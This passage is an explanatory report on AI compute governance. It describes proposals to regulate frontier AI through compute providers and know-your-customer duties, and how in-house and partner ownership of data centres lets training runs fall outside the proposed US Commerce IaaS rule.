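# Internal compute use by AI developers and the gap it leaves in rules on compute providers

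## Why AI rules were attached to the suppliers of computing power

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. The most advanced models need a great deal of it, and many developers rent it from companies that own large data centres. Since 2023, researchers and governments have proposed rules that work through these companies, known as compute providers. A provider would identify its largest customers, keep records of what they use, and tell the government when one of them trains a very large model. But some developers own their data centres, and others train in the data centres of a close partner. These developers may have no supplier and may not legally be anyone's customer, so rules about suppliers and customers can miss them.

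### Compute, training runs and thresholds

Current AI models are very large sets of adjustable numbers, called weights. In a training run, software feeds the model data (often text from the internet) and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. This takes an enormous number of operations, which are small calculations, mostly multiplying or adding two numbers. Legal texts use both operations, which measure the total work in a training run, and operations per second, which measure the capacity of the hardware.

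AI computing runs on specialised chips called AI accelerators, which perform many simple calculations at once. A single computer, or node, may hold several of them. Linked nodes form a cluster, and a data centre is the building that supplies the cluster with power, cooling and network connections.

Large training runs need large clusters of chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10^26 operations takes about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then at the cutting edge, working for 90 days at 34% of their theoretical peak. One chip would need nearly 15,000 years. The chips divide up a single job and have to exchange results throughout the run, so developers put them in one place and join them with very fast links. The number of chips needed falls as chips get faster and rises as runs get larger.

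A compute threshold makes a legal rule apply above a set figure, such as 10^26 operations. The best-known example comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe its terms in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Developers had to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data. Anyone with a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second also had to report its existence and location. A cluster running continuously at 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. As of February 2024, no publicly known model had used 10^26 operations in training.

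Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, and compute is a fairly good but imperfect proxy for that. From 2010 onwards, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, and general measures of performance improved with it in a regular way that researchers describe with "scaling laws". These laws are much worse at predicting when a particular ability will appear. Better algorithms also achieve the same performance with less compute, and a small specialised model, in biology for instance, can be dangerous well below any threshold meant for general-purpose systems. A compute threshold therefore works best as a first filter to identify the few projects that deserve a closer look.

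Training is also easier to monitor than use. Training a frontier model takes a great many chips under one operator's control for weeks or months. Answering users' requests (inference) takes more compute across the industry because there are so many requests, but a single copy of a finished model can run on relatively little hardware, and someone who steals the weights can run it anywhere. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that rules on deployment alone would come too late for the most severe risks.

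### The provider between regulator and developer

Chips are easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm at almost no cost, whereas chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and two users cannot both use the same chip at full capacity at the same time. Sastry and colleagues add that the supply chain is extremely narrow, with one company, TSMC, making the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s announced by Amazon's cloud business would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

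Yet a regulator who knows where the chips are and who owns them still knows little about what they are used for. A satellite photograph of a data centre looks the same whether the machines inside are training a new model or serving an old one. The compute provider, which operates the machines, is much better placed to tell the difference.

Heim and colleagues, several of them from the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked the idea out in detail. They treat the provider as an intermediary between the regulator and the developer. Governments already use private firms this way. Airlines, for example, must check passengers' identities, keep records on them, and refuse boarding in certain cases.

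One of the provider's four roles would be to secure the model. The provider guards the building, controls access to the hardware and runs the firewalls, so that a thief cannot copy the weights. Heim and colleagues think that a security-conscious provider and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

Record keeping means keeping track of who used which hardware and for how long. If a model later caused serious harm, investigators could use these records to trace it to the company that trained it. The provider might hand them over only when a law or warrant requires it, though a government could also require automatic reports for the largest runs.

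Verifying takes more effort because the provider has to check a developer's claim. If a developer declares that it spent three months training several small models, none above the threshold, the provider can compare this with its own data on how the cluster behaved and flag a mismatch for investigation.

Finally, the provider can enforce a rule because it controls the machines. The law could forbid it to give a developer access to a large cluster until the developer proves that it has notified the government of the planned run. Heim and colleagues treat enforcement as separate from verification. A provider might cut off a customer because of police intelligence that its own checks missed, and a violation that it does discover might lead to a fine rather than a loss of access.

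In 2024, providers were more ready for some of these roles than for others. They already kept records and suspended accounts as part of ordinary business. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could probably also recognise a large training run from technical data, but could not establish which dataset a customer had used without looking at the customer's code or data.

### Know-your-customer, from banks to data centres

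The part of this model that came closest to becoming law, the duty to identify customers, comes from banking. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act, as amended by the USA PATRIOT Act, requires financial institutions to identify their customers and the people who ultimately own or control them. They must also check risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. The shorthand for these duties is know-your-customer, or KYC.

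Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed extending the know-your-customer duty to compute providers. They started from a gap in American export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such rentals, partly because a provider can cut off a customer's access at any time, whereas an exported chip can't be recalled. To decide when to cut off access, the provider has to know who its customers are. Egan and Heim also wanted the scheme to alert the government early to risky models that American companies were developing at home.

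Under Egan and Heim's proposal, a provider would track how much compute each customer buys. When a customer approached a set threshold, the provider would collect the names of its directors and owners, check them against government lists, and ask in general terms what the compute was for. It would report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile and, where the rules required it, refuse to serve them. Egan and Heim suggested setting the first threshold at about the amount of compute used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, and reviewing it regularly.

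The history of bank reporting rules gave reasons for caution. American regulators did not enforce the rules between 1972 and 1985, and few institutions complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston prompted them to. To avoid reports on transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers also began splitting their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as structuring. A developer could similarly divide a training run among several providers, so that each would see only a piece below the reporting threshold. Egan and Heim proposed that providers share information, although they noted that US antitrust law might restrict this between competitors.

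Egan and Heim credit Microsoft and other AI researchers with earlier versions of the idea. President Trump had ordered identity checks on foreign users of American cloud services in January 2021, in Executive Order 13984, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). That order covered Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), the rental of processing, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. Executive Order 14110 then called for reports on foreign customers who used such services to train large AI models. The papers of 2023 and 2024 gave the reasons for applying the duty to frontier AI, and Heim and colleagues argued for extending it to domestic developers.

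The United States, the main focus of these papers, does not appear to have a general scheme of this kind in force in late 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) lists the rule meant to carry out the two orders as proposed and not enacted, though this database entry relies on a March 2025 copy of the text. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes the nearest American equivalent, an export control on remote access to advanced chips by companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

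### What makes the provider useful, and when it stops being useful

Compute providers appeal to regulators largely because there are so few of them. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental of large-scale compute, and each serves many AI developers, so a government could learn about a whole field of developers from a few companies. Most customers would never notice the scheme, since very few come close to a frontier threshold. Egan and Heim thought that this would spare it the notoriously high costs of know-your-customer (KYC) rules in banking. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022.

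Providers also already hold much of the necessary information because they bill by chip and by hour. A provider can calculate the most operations a customer could have performed from the number of chips, their speed and the hours billed, without reading the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer can give a false name or address but will find it very difficult or impossible to alter the billing record.

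Sastry and colleagues report that critics of licences for large-scale compute fear they would shield the biggest companies from competition. Customers might also move to countries with laxer rules, so all three papers treat international agreement as important. These problems are serious, but a regulator would face them even if every provider did its job honestly.

Another problem is that the "intermediary" model assumes the provider and the developer are separate parties whose interests differ enough for one to report on the other. A provider with many customers may well report one of them and risk losing the contract rather than face a penalty. But a provider that is also the developer, or owns a large share of it, stands to profit from the training run it is supposed to report. Heim and colleagues write that such firms have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". Billing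 records also lose much of their value, because there may be no outside customer to bill and no independent party to keep the books.

The papers anticipated this gap. Egan and Heim wrote that it "could be desirable" for large technology companies to monitor and record their internal use of compute in line with the scheme, but left the matter for further research. Heim and colleagues argued more firmly that a company should not escape oversight by labelling its use "internal provisions" or by failing to call itself a customer. They preferred the term "compute provider" to "cloud provider" partly because it includes firms such as Meta, which supply compute mainly to themselves.

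How much this matters depends on who the large developers are. Sastry and colleagues write that most AI development takes place on rented chips, but also that most major developers of large models are either subsidiaries of the big cloud companies or have compute partnerships with them. Both can be true because the many developers who simply rent are mostly small. A threshold of 10^26 operations is aimed at the few large ones, and it is an open question whether their computing involves a provider and a customer at all.

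## Who owns the computers on which frontier models are trained

Of the five American developers with the most compute, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which SpaceX acquired) are part of companies that own large numbers of chips. These estimates come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. At first glance, a rule on renting compute would cover OpenAI and Anthropic but not the other three.

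By late 2026 this division was already becoming less clear. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own lab. Anthropic has begun to lease chips and buildings separately and to hire contractors to run them. Because several companies share the work in deals like these, it is not obvious which one is the compute provider.

### What "owning compute" can mean

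Different companies can perform at least five functions in providing and using a training cluster. One company owns the building, with its power supply and cooling. Another may own the chips. A third may operate the cluster, which means keeping the machines and the network running and starting and stopping jobs. The developer uses the cluster and decides what to train on it. Some company also holds the usage logs, which record which machines ran, for whom and for how long. Heim and colleagues focus on companies that "own and operate" data centres, as if one company always did both.

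Different companies perform these functions partly because buildings last longer than chips. Anthropic's chip leases run for five years, while some of its power and building contracts run for twenty, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), a trade newsletter's reading of the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. A landlord can therefore expect to house several generations of chips in the same building.

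A regulator who wants to know about a training run needs the logs, which the owner of the computers may not have. A landlord can read the electricity meter, and a company that leases out chips knows how many it has delivered, but the logs probably stay with whoever runs the machines.

Even the operator may see only part of the developer's work. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic has built software that assigns jobs to chips across its suppliers. Each supplier can log what happens on its own machines, but probably only Anthropic can see the total.

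The table shows who usually performs each function, starting with the arrangement in which the provider and developer are closest. Contracts vary, and the column on logs is inferred from who runs the machines.

| Arrangement | Current example | Owns the building | Owns the chips | Operates the cluster | Uses it | Holds the usage logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta and its AI lab | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
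| Companies in one group | Google and Google DeepMind; SpaceX and SpaceXAI | Parent company | Parent company | Parent company or the lab | The lab | The group |
| Joint venture or financing vehicle | Meta's Hyperion site; the vehicle that leases Google chips to Anthropic | Investors, sometimes with the developer, or a separate landlord | Investors' vehicle or developer | Developer or contractor | Developer | Developer or contractor |
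| Cloud partner with shares in the developer | Amazon and Anthropic; Microsoft and OpenAI | Cloud partner | Cloud partner | Cloud partner | Developer | Cloud partner, for its own machines |
| Colocation | Anthropic Direct, with leased chips | Landlord | Developer or a leasing company | Developer or contractor | Developer | Developer or contractor |
| Independent cloud | Oracle and OpenAI; Lambda and Anthropic | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company | Cloud company | Developer | Cloud company, for its own machines |

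### From Meta's own data centres to rented clouds

Meta comes closest to being a single company that both develops models and owns the computers they are trained on. Its AI lab is a division of Meta, and Meta owns most of the chips the lab uses. A training run on those chips needs no contract or invoice. Calling this "one company" may still be a simplification, because large companies often hold individual sites through subsidiaries. Epoch AI notes that Meta also rents extra capacity from Google and from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI. Meta is an ordinary customer for that part of its compute.

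Google divides its fleet of chips among Google DeepMind, its own products such as search, and its cloud customers. An outside developer that rents a thousand chips from Google signs a contract and receives a bill, but when DeepMind uses a thousand identical chips, the corporate group is supplying itself, even if its accountants record an internal charge.

SpaceX is in a similar position. Before SpaceX took it over, xAI was the only major stand-alone AI developer that owned most of its compute. SpaceX then began taking in outside customers. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's share prospectus records a contract with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters. The two companies have since expanded the arrangement to as much as $120.5 billion, running into 2029. Either side can end it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire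 in early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. SpaceX could therefore take back a rented cluster within months and give it to its own lab without moving the chips.

In a joint venture or financing vehicle, outside investors put up much of the money and legally own the building, the chips or both. Epoch AI reports that some of xAI's data centres have owners of this kind and that Meta's Hyperion site will too. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a vehicle that bought Google's AI chips (TPUs) and leases them to Anthropic carries about $35 billion of debt. The chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that. Forkast, a trade news site, puts Anthropic's total chip-lease debt in such vehicles at $71 billion. The investors need to know that the tenant will pay the rent, but they have little reason to know which model the chips are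 training.

In January 2025, the AI chips designed by Google, Amazon and Microsoft were still not for sale, and developers could use them only through those companies' clouds. Anthropic can now lease TPUs outside Google's cloud. Google may still know roughly how many of these TPUs there are, but another company can run them.

Colocation normally means that a developer puts its own chips in someone else's building. Anthropic is pursuing a version of this with leased chips, under the name Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that outside partners find the land, power and buildings and then manage the data centres for Anthropic. The first such facility opened in 2026, and Anthropic names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services. In August 2026 Macquarie (2026), an Australian financial group, announced Theseus Infrastructure, a platform that its funds will own together with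 the Singaporean investor GIC. Theseus will build data centres specifically for Anthropic and lease them to it for long periods. A chain like this needs no cloud company. Anthropic rents the building from a landlord and the chips from a leasing company, and Fluidstack, which may well know the most about the machines, is a contractor.

Know-your-customer proposals were designed for developers that rent from an independent cloud company. OpenAI rents from Oracle, including at sites that carry the "Stargate" name, and from CoreWeave. Anthropic has signed contracts worth up to $44.6 billion with Nscale and about $41.3 billion with Lambda, both smaller cloud companies. An independent provider may still depend on other companies. Most of the Lambda deal can lapse if Lambda fails to secure a lease on the building in time. Microsoft rents some compute from smaller clouds and passes it on to its own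 customers, so a training run may have two providers, only one of which deals with the developer.

A provider can also depend commercially on a developer that owns no shares in it. Global Data Center Hub compares a developer like Anthropic to a store chain that signs a long lease before the mall is built, so that the builder can borrow against the lease. A small provider whose loans depend on rent from one tenant would hesitate to report that tenant.

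### How investment ties a cloud company to a developer

Linked providers are cloud companies that own part of a developer or have built facilities for it alone. They are legally separate from the developer but not at arm's length. The best public evidence on these links is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a staff report that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published in January 2025. The FTC, which enforces competition and consumer law, had ordered five companies to hand over documents on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The documents run to September 2024. Staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they blacked out or aggregated many details to protect trade secrets.

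In these partnerships, a cloud company tends to invest in a developer that promises to spend much of the money on that company's cloud. For example, Google had invested about $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed to spending at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Google gets shares and the cash returns to it as sales, so its real contribution is computing, at the cost of providing it. This is close to paying for shares in compute credits, although the investment and the cloud contract may be separate documents.

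At least one of the cloud companies said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate deals, negotiated by separate teams. FTC staff nevertheless saw signs in the internal documents that several of the companies considered the two linked. One company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. Another noted that the risk was small because it could reassign the capacity to other customers or its own projects if the developer could not pay.

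Revenue sharing gives the provider a further interest in the developer's success. FTC staff confirmed that more than one of the partnerships included it. The provider can earn rent while a model is in training and a share of sales once it is on the market, and its stake in the developer may gain value. A report that delayed the training run could cost the provider all three.

Exclusivity tied some partners even more closely. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and in 2020 announced a supercomputer built only for OpenAI. A milder term required at least one developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as current as those it sold directly. Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's exclusive provider, as OpenAI now also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave, so the FTC's findings are best read as a record of the terms in 2024.

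The sums have since grown much larger. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that an amended version of Anthropic's prospectus from November 2026 lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, or $276.2 billion in total. Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as the suppliers deliver. All three suppliers have invested in Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that the shares Google and Amazon receive carry no votes. This matters for any rule that defines affiliates by control, because a company can have billions of dollars at stake in a developer without controlling it.

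Linked providers also learn a lot about the developers they partner with. According to the FTC, at least one cloud company saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue. At least one partnership let the two companies place engineers in each other's teams. One cloud company called its partnership a "crystal ball" for the future needs of AI infrastructure. An ordinary cloud customer would probably not share so much. A linked provider may therefore be better able than most providers to describe a developer's training plans, but also more reluctant to do so.

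A developer and a cloud provider linked to it can still have conflicting interests. Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it, might put their own compute needs first, and could use what they learn about its business against it. A cloud company with its own AI lab might welcome a regulator slowing down a rival, even one it partly owns. Heim and colleagues' worry about collusion is strongest where the provider and the developer belong to the same group. A linked provider has reasons both to collude with the developer and to want it restrained, and which are stronger probably depends on how much the provider's own lab competes with the developer.

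### How much frontier compute is owned and how much is rented

Developers rarely publish how many chips they use, so Epoch AI estimates the number from available evidence, such as a company's electrical capacity, its spending on compute or features of its data centres visible by satellite. It expresses the estimate as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, dividing each chip's peak speed in low-precision calculations by that of an H100. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI then runs a simulation that repeatedly draws each uncertain figure from a range of plausible values, and reports the median and a 90% interval.

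The median estimates of computing capacity at the end of 2025 were about 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, which add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* attributes virtually all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity to their cloud partners, so roughly 48% of the total was rented. The other 52% or so was mostly internal provision, meaning compute supplied within one company or group.

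This split is rough. The interval for Google DeepMind runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between its lab, its products and its cloud customers. With the two renters at their medians, the rented share would fall to about 38% if all three in-house labs were at the top of their ranges, and rise to about 58% if they were at the bottom. The split also counts Meta's rented capacity as in-house, which somewhat understates the rented share.

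Some developers rent compute from their own shareholders. At the end of 2025, Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google, and Microsoft was one of OpenAI's main suppliers. Epoch AI's figures do not separate shareholders from independent providers, but the share of frontier compute that came from cloud companies with no stake in their customer must have been well below 48%.

The figures also do not separate training from research and serving users. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development in 2025. Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute bill on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest on training, research and its own use of its models. It describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Outsiders cannot tell which building a particular model was trained in unless someone with access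 to the records tells them.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These figures don't show who owns the computers used to train frontier models, because much of this compute serves cloud customers or products such as advertising systems and isn't used for frontier models at all. Epoch AI also assigns ownership informally, so it may attribute chips to a technology company when they legally belong to a joint venture, and it warns against using the figures for financial analysis. A regulator who went by legal title would count less compute as internally owned and more as owned by special-purpose companies.

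### Whether developers are moving towards ownership

Developers that used to rent from cloud providers are gaining more control over hardware, but mostly without buying it. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Over the same six months, its commitments under leases that it had signed but that had not yet begun rose from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion.

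Anthropic's contracts also show how far the change might go. Tom's Hardware lists named deals worth about $657 billion, excluding a looser estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity due between 2028 and 2031. Chip leases from Broadcom and a hardware supply agreement with AMD make up about $181 billion, or 28%, of the total. This percentage is only a guide, because the sums mix minimums, upper limits and estimates and cover different periods. The share of such deals in the capacity Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 was close to zero. Anthropic expects its Direct programme to take a growing share of its compute investment.

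AI developers may eventually own their computers outright. Anthropic has considered designing its own chips, though The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported that the plans were at an early stage and might never be carried out. Epoch AI wrote in early 2026 that OpenAI was also reportedly interested in investing in its own compute.

SpaceX has moved in the other direction, from supplying mainly itself to renting out capacity. Forkast also reports preliminary talks between Anthropic and Meta about compute, although Meta had no cloud division when Epoch AI compiled its ownership data. Anthropic's commitments to the three large clouds run as late as 2036, so it will remain a cloud customer for years even if Direct succeeds. The largest developers will most likely use several arrangements at once and move work between them. A provider's report on one of these developers could then be accurate and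 still omit the clusters that the developer runs for itself.

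## How a rule about customers misses a firm's own training

Heim and colleagues warned that a company might escape oversight by calling its compute "internal provisions". The US Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024 would not have prevented this, and many companies would have escaped oversight under it without using that label.

A company may fall outside such a rule because it is integrated, meaning that it both develops models and owns the computers. Meta, for example, built data centres to run its social networks, and its AI lab now trains models on Meta's machines. Meta has no supplier for this work and did not change its contracts or structure to escape a rule. A company may also fall outside the rule by relabelling, which means changing contracts or corporate structure so that the same training on the same machines no longer fits the legal wording. For instance, a group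 might cancel the written contract between its cloud subsidiary and its AI lab and let the lab use the chips informally.

Lawmakers can deal with relabelling through an anti-avoidance clause, which lets a regulator or court ignore an arrangement made to escape the rule. Such a clause wouldn't affect Meta, which owns data centres for reasons unrelated to AI rules. To reach an integrated company, a rule has to define providers and customers broadly enough to include it.

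### The wording of the proposed rule

The text appears in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau was mainly worried about foreign hackers who rent American servers, launch attacks from them and move to new ones before investigators catch up, so it wrote the rule around rented servers.

The rule would give American providers of Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) two main duties. Each provider would run a Customer Identification Program, collecting names, addresses and payment details and verifying the identity of foreign customers. The provider would also report to Commerce within 15 days of learning of a transaction that could lead to a foreign person training a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The report would include the estimated number of operations, the dates of the run, the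 type of chip and the measures protecting the model's weights. The proposal sets no compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately and said they might include training compute.

Whether internal use triggers either duty depends on the definitions in section 7.301. An IaaS product is something "offered to a consumer" that provides processing, storage or similar resources on which the consumer can run software of its choice. Free trials count, as do whole machines reserved for one customer. But there has to be a consumer, and the bureau explains that this consumer does not control the hardware and instead "contracts with a third party" for access. A company training on its own cluster controls the hardware and has no third party to contract with, so the cluster is not an IaaS product, however large it is.

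A provider is any US person, including a company, that "offers" an IaaS product. Google is clearly a provider because it rents compute to the public. SpaceX probably became one when it began renting clusters to Anthropic and Google. Meta probably is not one, because it has no cloud business. The bureau estimated that the rule would directly affect about 25 providers, or up to 1,837 firms if every American telecommunications reseller also resold IaaS. These estimates count sellers, so they would exclude a company that supplies compute only to itself.

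Google is a provider, but the rule still doesn't cover its own training. Providers must identify their customers, and a customer is someone who "contracts with" a provider to create or maintain an account. A company can't make a contract with itself. Two divisions of Google can agree on how many chips each will get, but neither could sue the other for breaking the agreement.

An account is a "formal business relationship" for supplying IaaS products to a person, with records of the transactions. Internal use fits the part about records quite well, since a large company will normally record which team used which machines, but it lacks the business relationship between two parties.

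A regulator might get around this by arguing that an AI lab is a separate person from the company it belongs to. The rule defines a person as an individual or an entity, and its list of entities includes a "group" and a "subgroup" as well as a corporation, so a lab could perhaps count as a subgroup. Treating the lab as a customer would be a stretch, though, because it would still need a contract with its own company.

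The definition of "transaction" is the widest, covering any "transfer of value", including investments and mergers as well as ordinary purchases. A single company that moves chips from its advertising business to its AI lab transfers nothing to anyone else, but a company that lets another company in its group use 60,000 chips arguably does transfer value, even without payment.

The definition also includes arrangements designed to evade the rule, but only section 7.307, which lets Commerce restrict the accounts of foreign hackers or of customers in certain countries. The duty to report training is in section 7.308, so the definition lacks the anti-avoidance clause needed to address relabelling. As AGORA's copy of the text confirms, the evasion wording would not cover a group that restructured itself to avoid training reports, although the new arrangement might still be a transfer of value.

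Even the penalties are designed around sales. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a cloud contract worth a billion dollars, the fine could reach $2 billion. If a corporate group's lab paid nothing for its compute, a court would have to estimate the transaction's value or fall back on the fixed amount.

### The limit to foreign persons

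The rule exempts an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, which for frontier AI is an even larger gap than internal use. A beneficial owner is an individual who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would have to establish that a customer is American, but it would then have no further duties for that account.

The five developers with the most compute are all American companies or parts of American groups. So even when OpenAI or Anthropic trains on rented chips, the provider would normally have nothing to report.

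The rule also leaves out some sellers. Several commenters on an earlier notice argued that Commerce had no authority to include the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that a foreign subsidiary is not a US provider. A foreign branch still counts, because it is part of the same legal company. An American cloud company could therefore avoid the direct duties for some customers by serving them through a foreign subsidiary.

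Some of these subsidiaries might still fall under the rule as foreign resellers. If a subsidiary has an account with its American parent and resells the parent's capacity, the parent must ensure that the subsidiary identifies its customers and passes on reports of large training runs. Without such an account, the reseller provisions do not apply. A group could therefore change whether they apply by changing how it supplies its subsidiary.

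### Examples that reach beyond an ordinary rental

Section 7.308 illustrates the reporting duty with four examples. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a large model on an American provider's infrastructure.

In another example, an American company buys shares in a foreign company and pays partly in credits for its own compute. The American company must report the transaction if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a large model. A provider therefore could not avoid reporting a foreign developer by taking shares instead of cash. The arrangement resembles the partnerships that the Federal Trade Commission studied.

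In the remaining examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign client. If the model at first seems too small or harmless to report, the company must report it once changes during training give the company reason to think otherwise. If the company's computers are in someone else's building, the bureau makes the company responsible for reporting, not the landlord.

A client who orders a finished model runs no software on the provider's machines, so these last examples fit the definition of IaaS badly. They fit the definition of a "covered transaction" better, because it requires only a transaction "by, for, or on behalf of" a foreign person that could result in the training of a large model. That definition does not mention customers or accounts, so the reporting duty may cover some arrangements that the identification duty does not.

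The reach of the reporting duty is uncertain. It falls on "each U.S. IaaS provider", but the examples about investment and training for a client call the reporting company only a "U.S. person". If Meta trained a model for a foreign client, the examples suggest that it should report, but the main text suggests that it need not. The law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, describes the duty as covering transactions between the provider and a foreign person. The rule's wording is broader and also covers deals that someone else makes on a foreign person's behalf.

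Every example involves at least two companies, one of them foreign. None describes a company that trains its own model on its own computers.

### One training run in six settings

Suppose a developer plans a run of 10^26 operations on about 60,000 H100 chips in the United States, and the resulting model will meet the technical conditions Commerce has set. Either the developer or an American company owns the computers. The table shows how the proposed text would apply to this run. The answers are interpretations, since no court or agency has ruled on them.

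| Setting | American developer | Foreign developer | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cloud | No report | Report | Whether the developer is foreign |
| Own data centre, one legal company | No report | No report | Nobody offers compute to anyone else |
| Sister company, with a contract | No report | Probably a report | Whether a sister company can be a customer |
| Sister company, without a contract | No report | Unclear | Whether shared compute is a transaction |
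| Cloud partner with shares in the developer | No report | Report | Whether the developer is foreign |
| Colocation, with the developer's own chips | No report | Probably no report | Whether the landlord supplies computing |

A foreign developer that trains a model on an independent cloud has a contract, an account and a bill, and the provider must verify its identity and report the run. If the developer is American and has no foreign beneficial owners, the provider can run the same job on the same chips without reporting it.

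A developer that trains a model in its own data centre has no compute provider to report the run, whatever the developer's nationality. The rule may treat a foreign company operating in the United States as American, because it defines a US person to include anyone located there. Even then, the company would not have to report its own run, because it is not offering compute to anyone. A foreign developer could therefore avoid a report by owning its computers, which is odd for a rule aimed at foreign threats.

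Sister companies are harder to classify. If one subsidiary of an American group owns the chips and another, organised in Britain, trains models on them, the British lab is a foreign person even though its parent is American. If the subsidiaries have a written contract, the lab looks like a customer, and the chip-owning subsidiary could hardly claim not to know about the training run. The rule counts being aware that something is highly probable, and deliberately avoiding the facts, as knowledge.

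The group could still argue that its infrastructure subsidiary does not "offer" anything if it serves only the lab, and that a sister company is not a "third party". The rule defines neither term. These arguments would be weaker for a group like Google, which sells compute to outsiders and so is already a provider.

Without a contract, the lab is probably not a customer and has no account, so the identification duty would not apply. The reporting duty might still apply, because it requires only a transaction, and free use of tens of thousands of chips is worth a great deal. But the group could reply that it merely allocated its own resources, and the text is unclear on this point. Relabelling would be easiest here, because the group controls both parties and can do without a contract.

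A cloud partner that owns shares in the developer has the same duties under the rule as an independent cloud provider. It must report if the developer is foreign, as the investment example makes explicit. This is a problem because the partner has a stake in the success of the company it would be reporting on. Commerce would not have to rely entirely on the partner's reports, however, because it could assess a provider's compliance and request an audit of its Customer Identification Program.

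In the colocation case, the foreign developer brings its own chips to an American landlord's building. The landlord supplies space, power and cooling, none of which is processing or storage. It may also supply a network connection, and the definition of IaaS includes networks, but the developer controls the computers that do the training, so the landlord probably has nothing to report.

This result is less clear when a developer leases its chips. The proposed rule includes "bare-metal" servers, which a provider owns and reserves for one customer. A developer that leases chips and hires a contractor to run them has a similar arrangement in practice, but one company may own the chips while another operates them. It is unclear which of them, if either, would be offering an IaaS product.

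If Congress or Commerce removed the limit to foreign persons, the American column would match the foreign one. The rule would cover OpenAI's and Anthropic's runs on rented clouds, but runs by Google, Meta and SpaceX on their own machines would mostly remain outside it or in doubt. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, extending the rule to Americans would have brought in roughly half of the five largest developers' capacity.

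### California's computing-cluster clause

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was not limited to foreign customers. It also covered a broader range of companies, because its duties fell on anyone who "operates a computing cluster" (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). A company did not have to offer compute to the public to be covered, so Meta could count as an operator.

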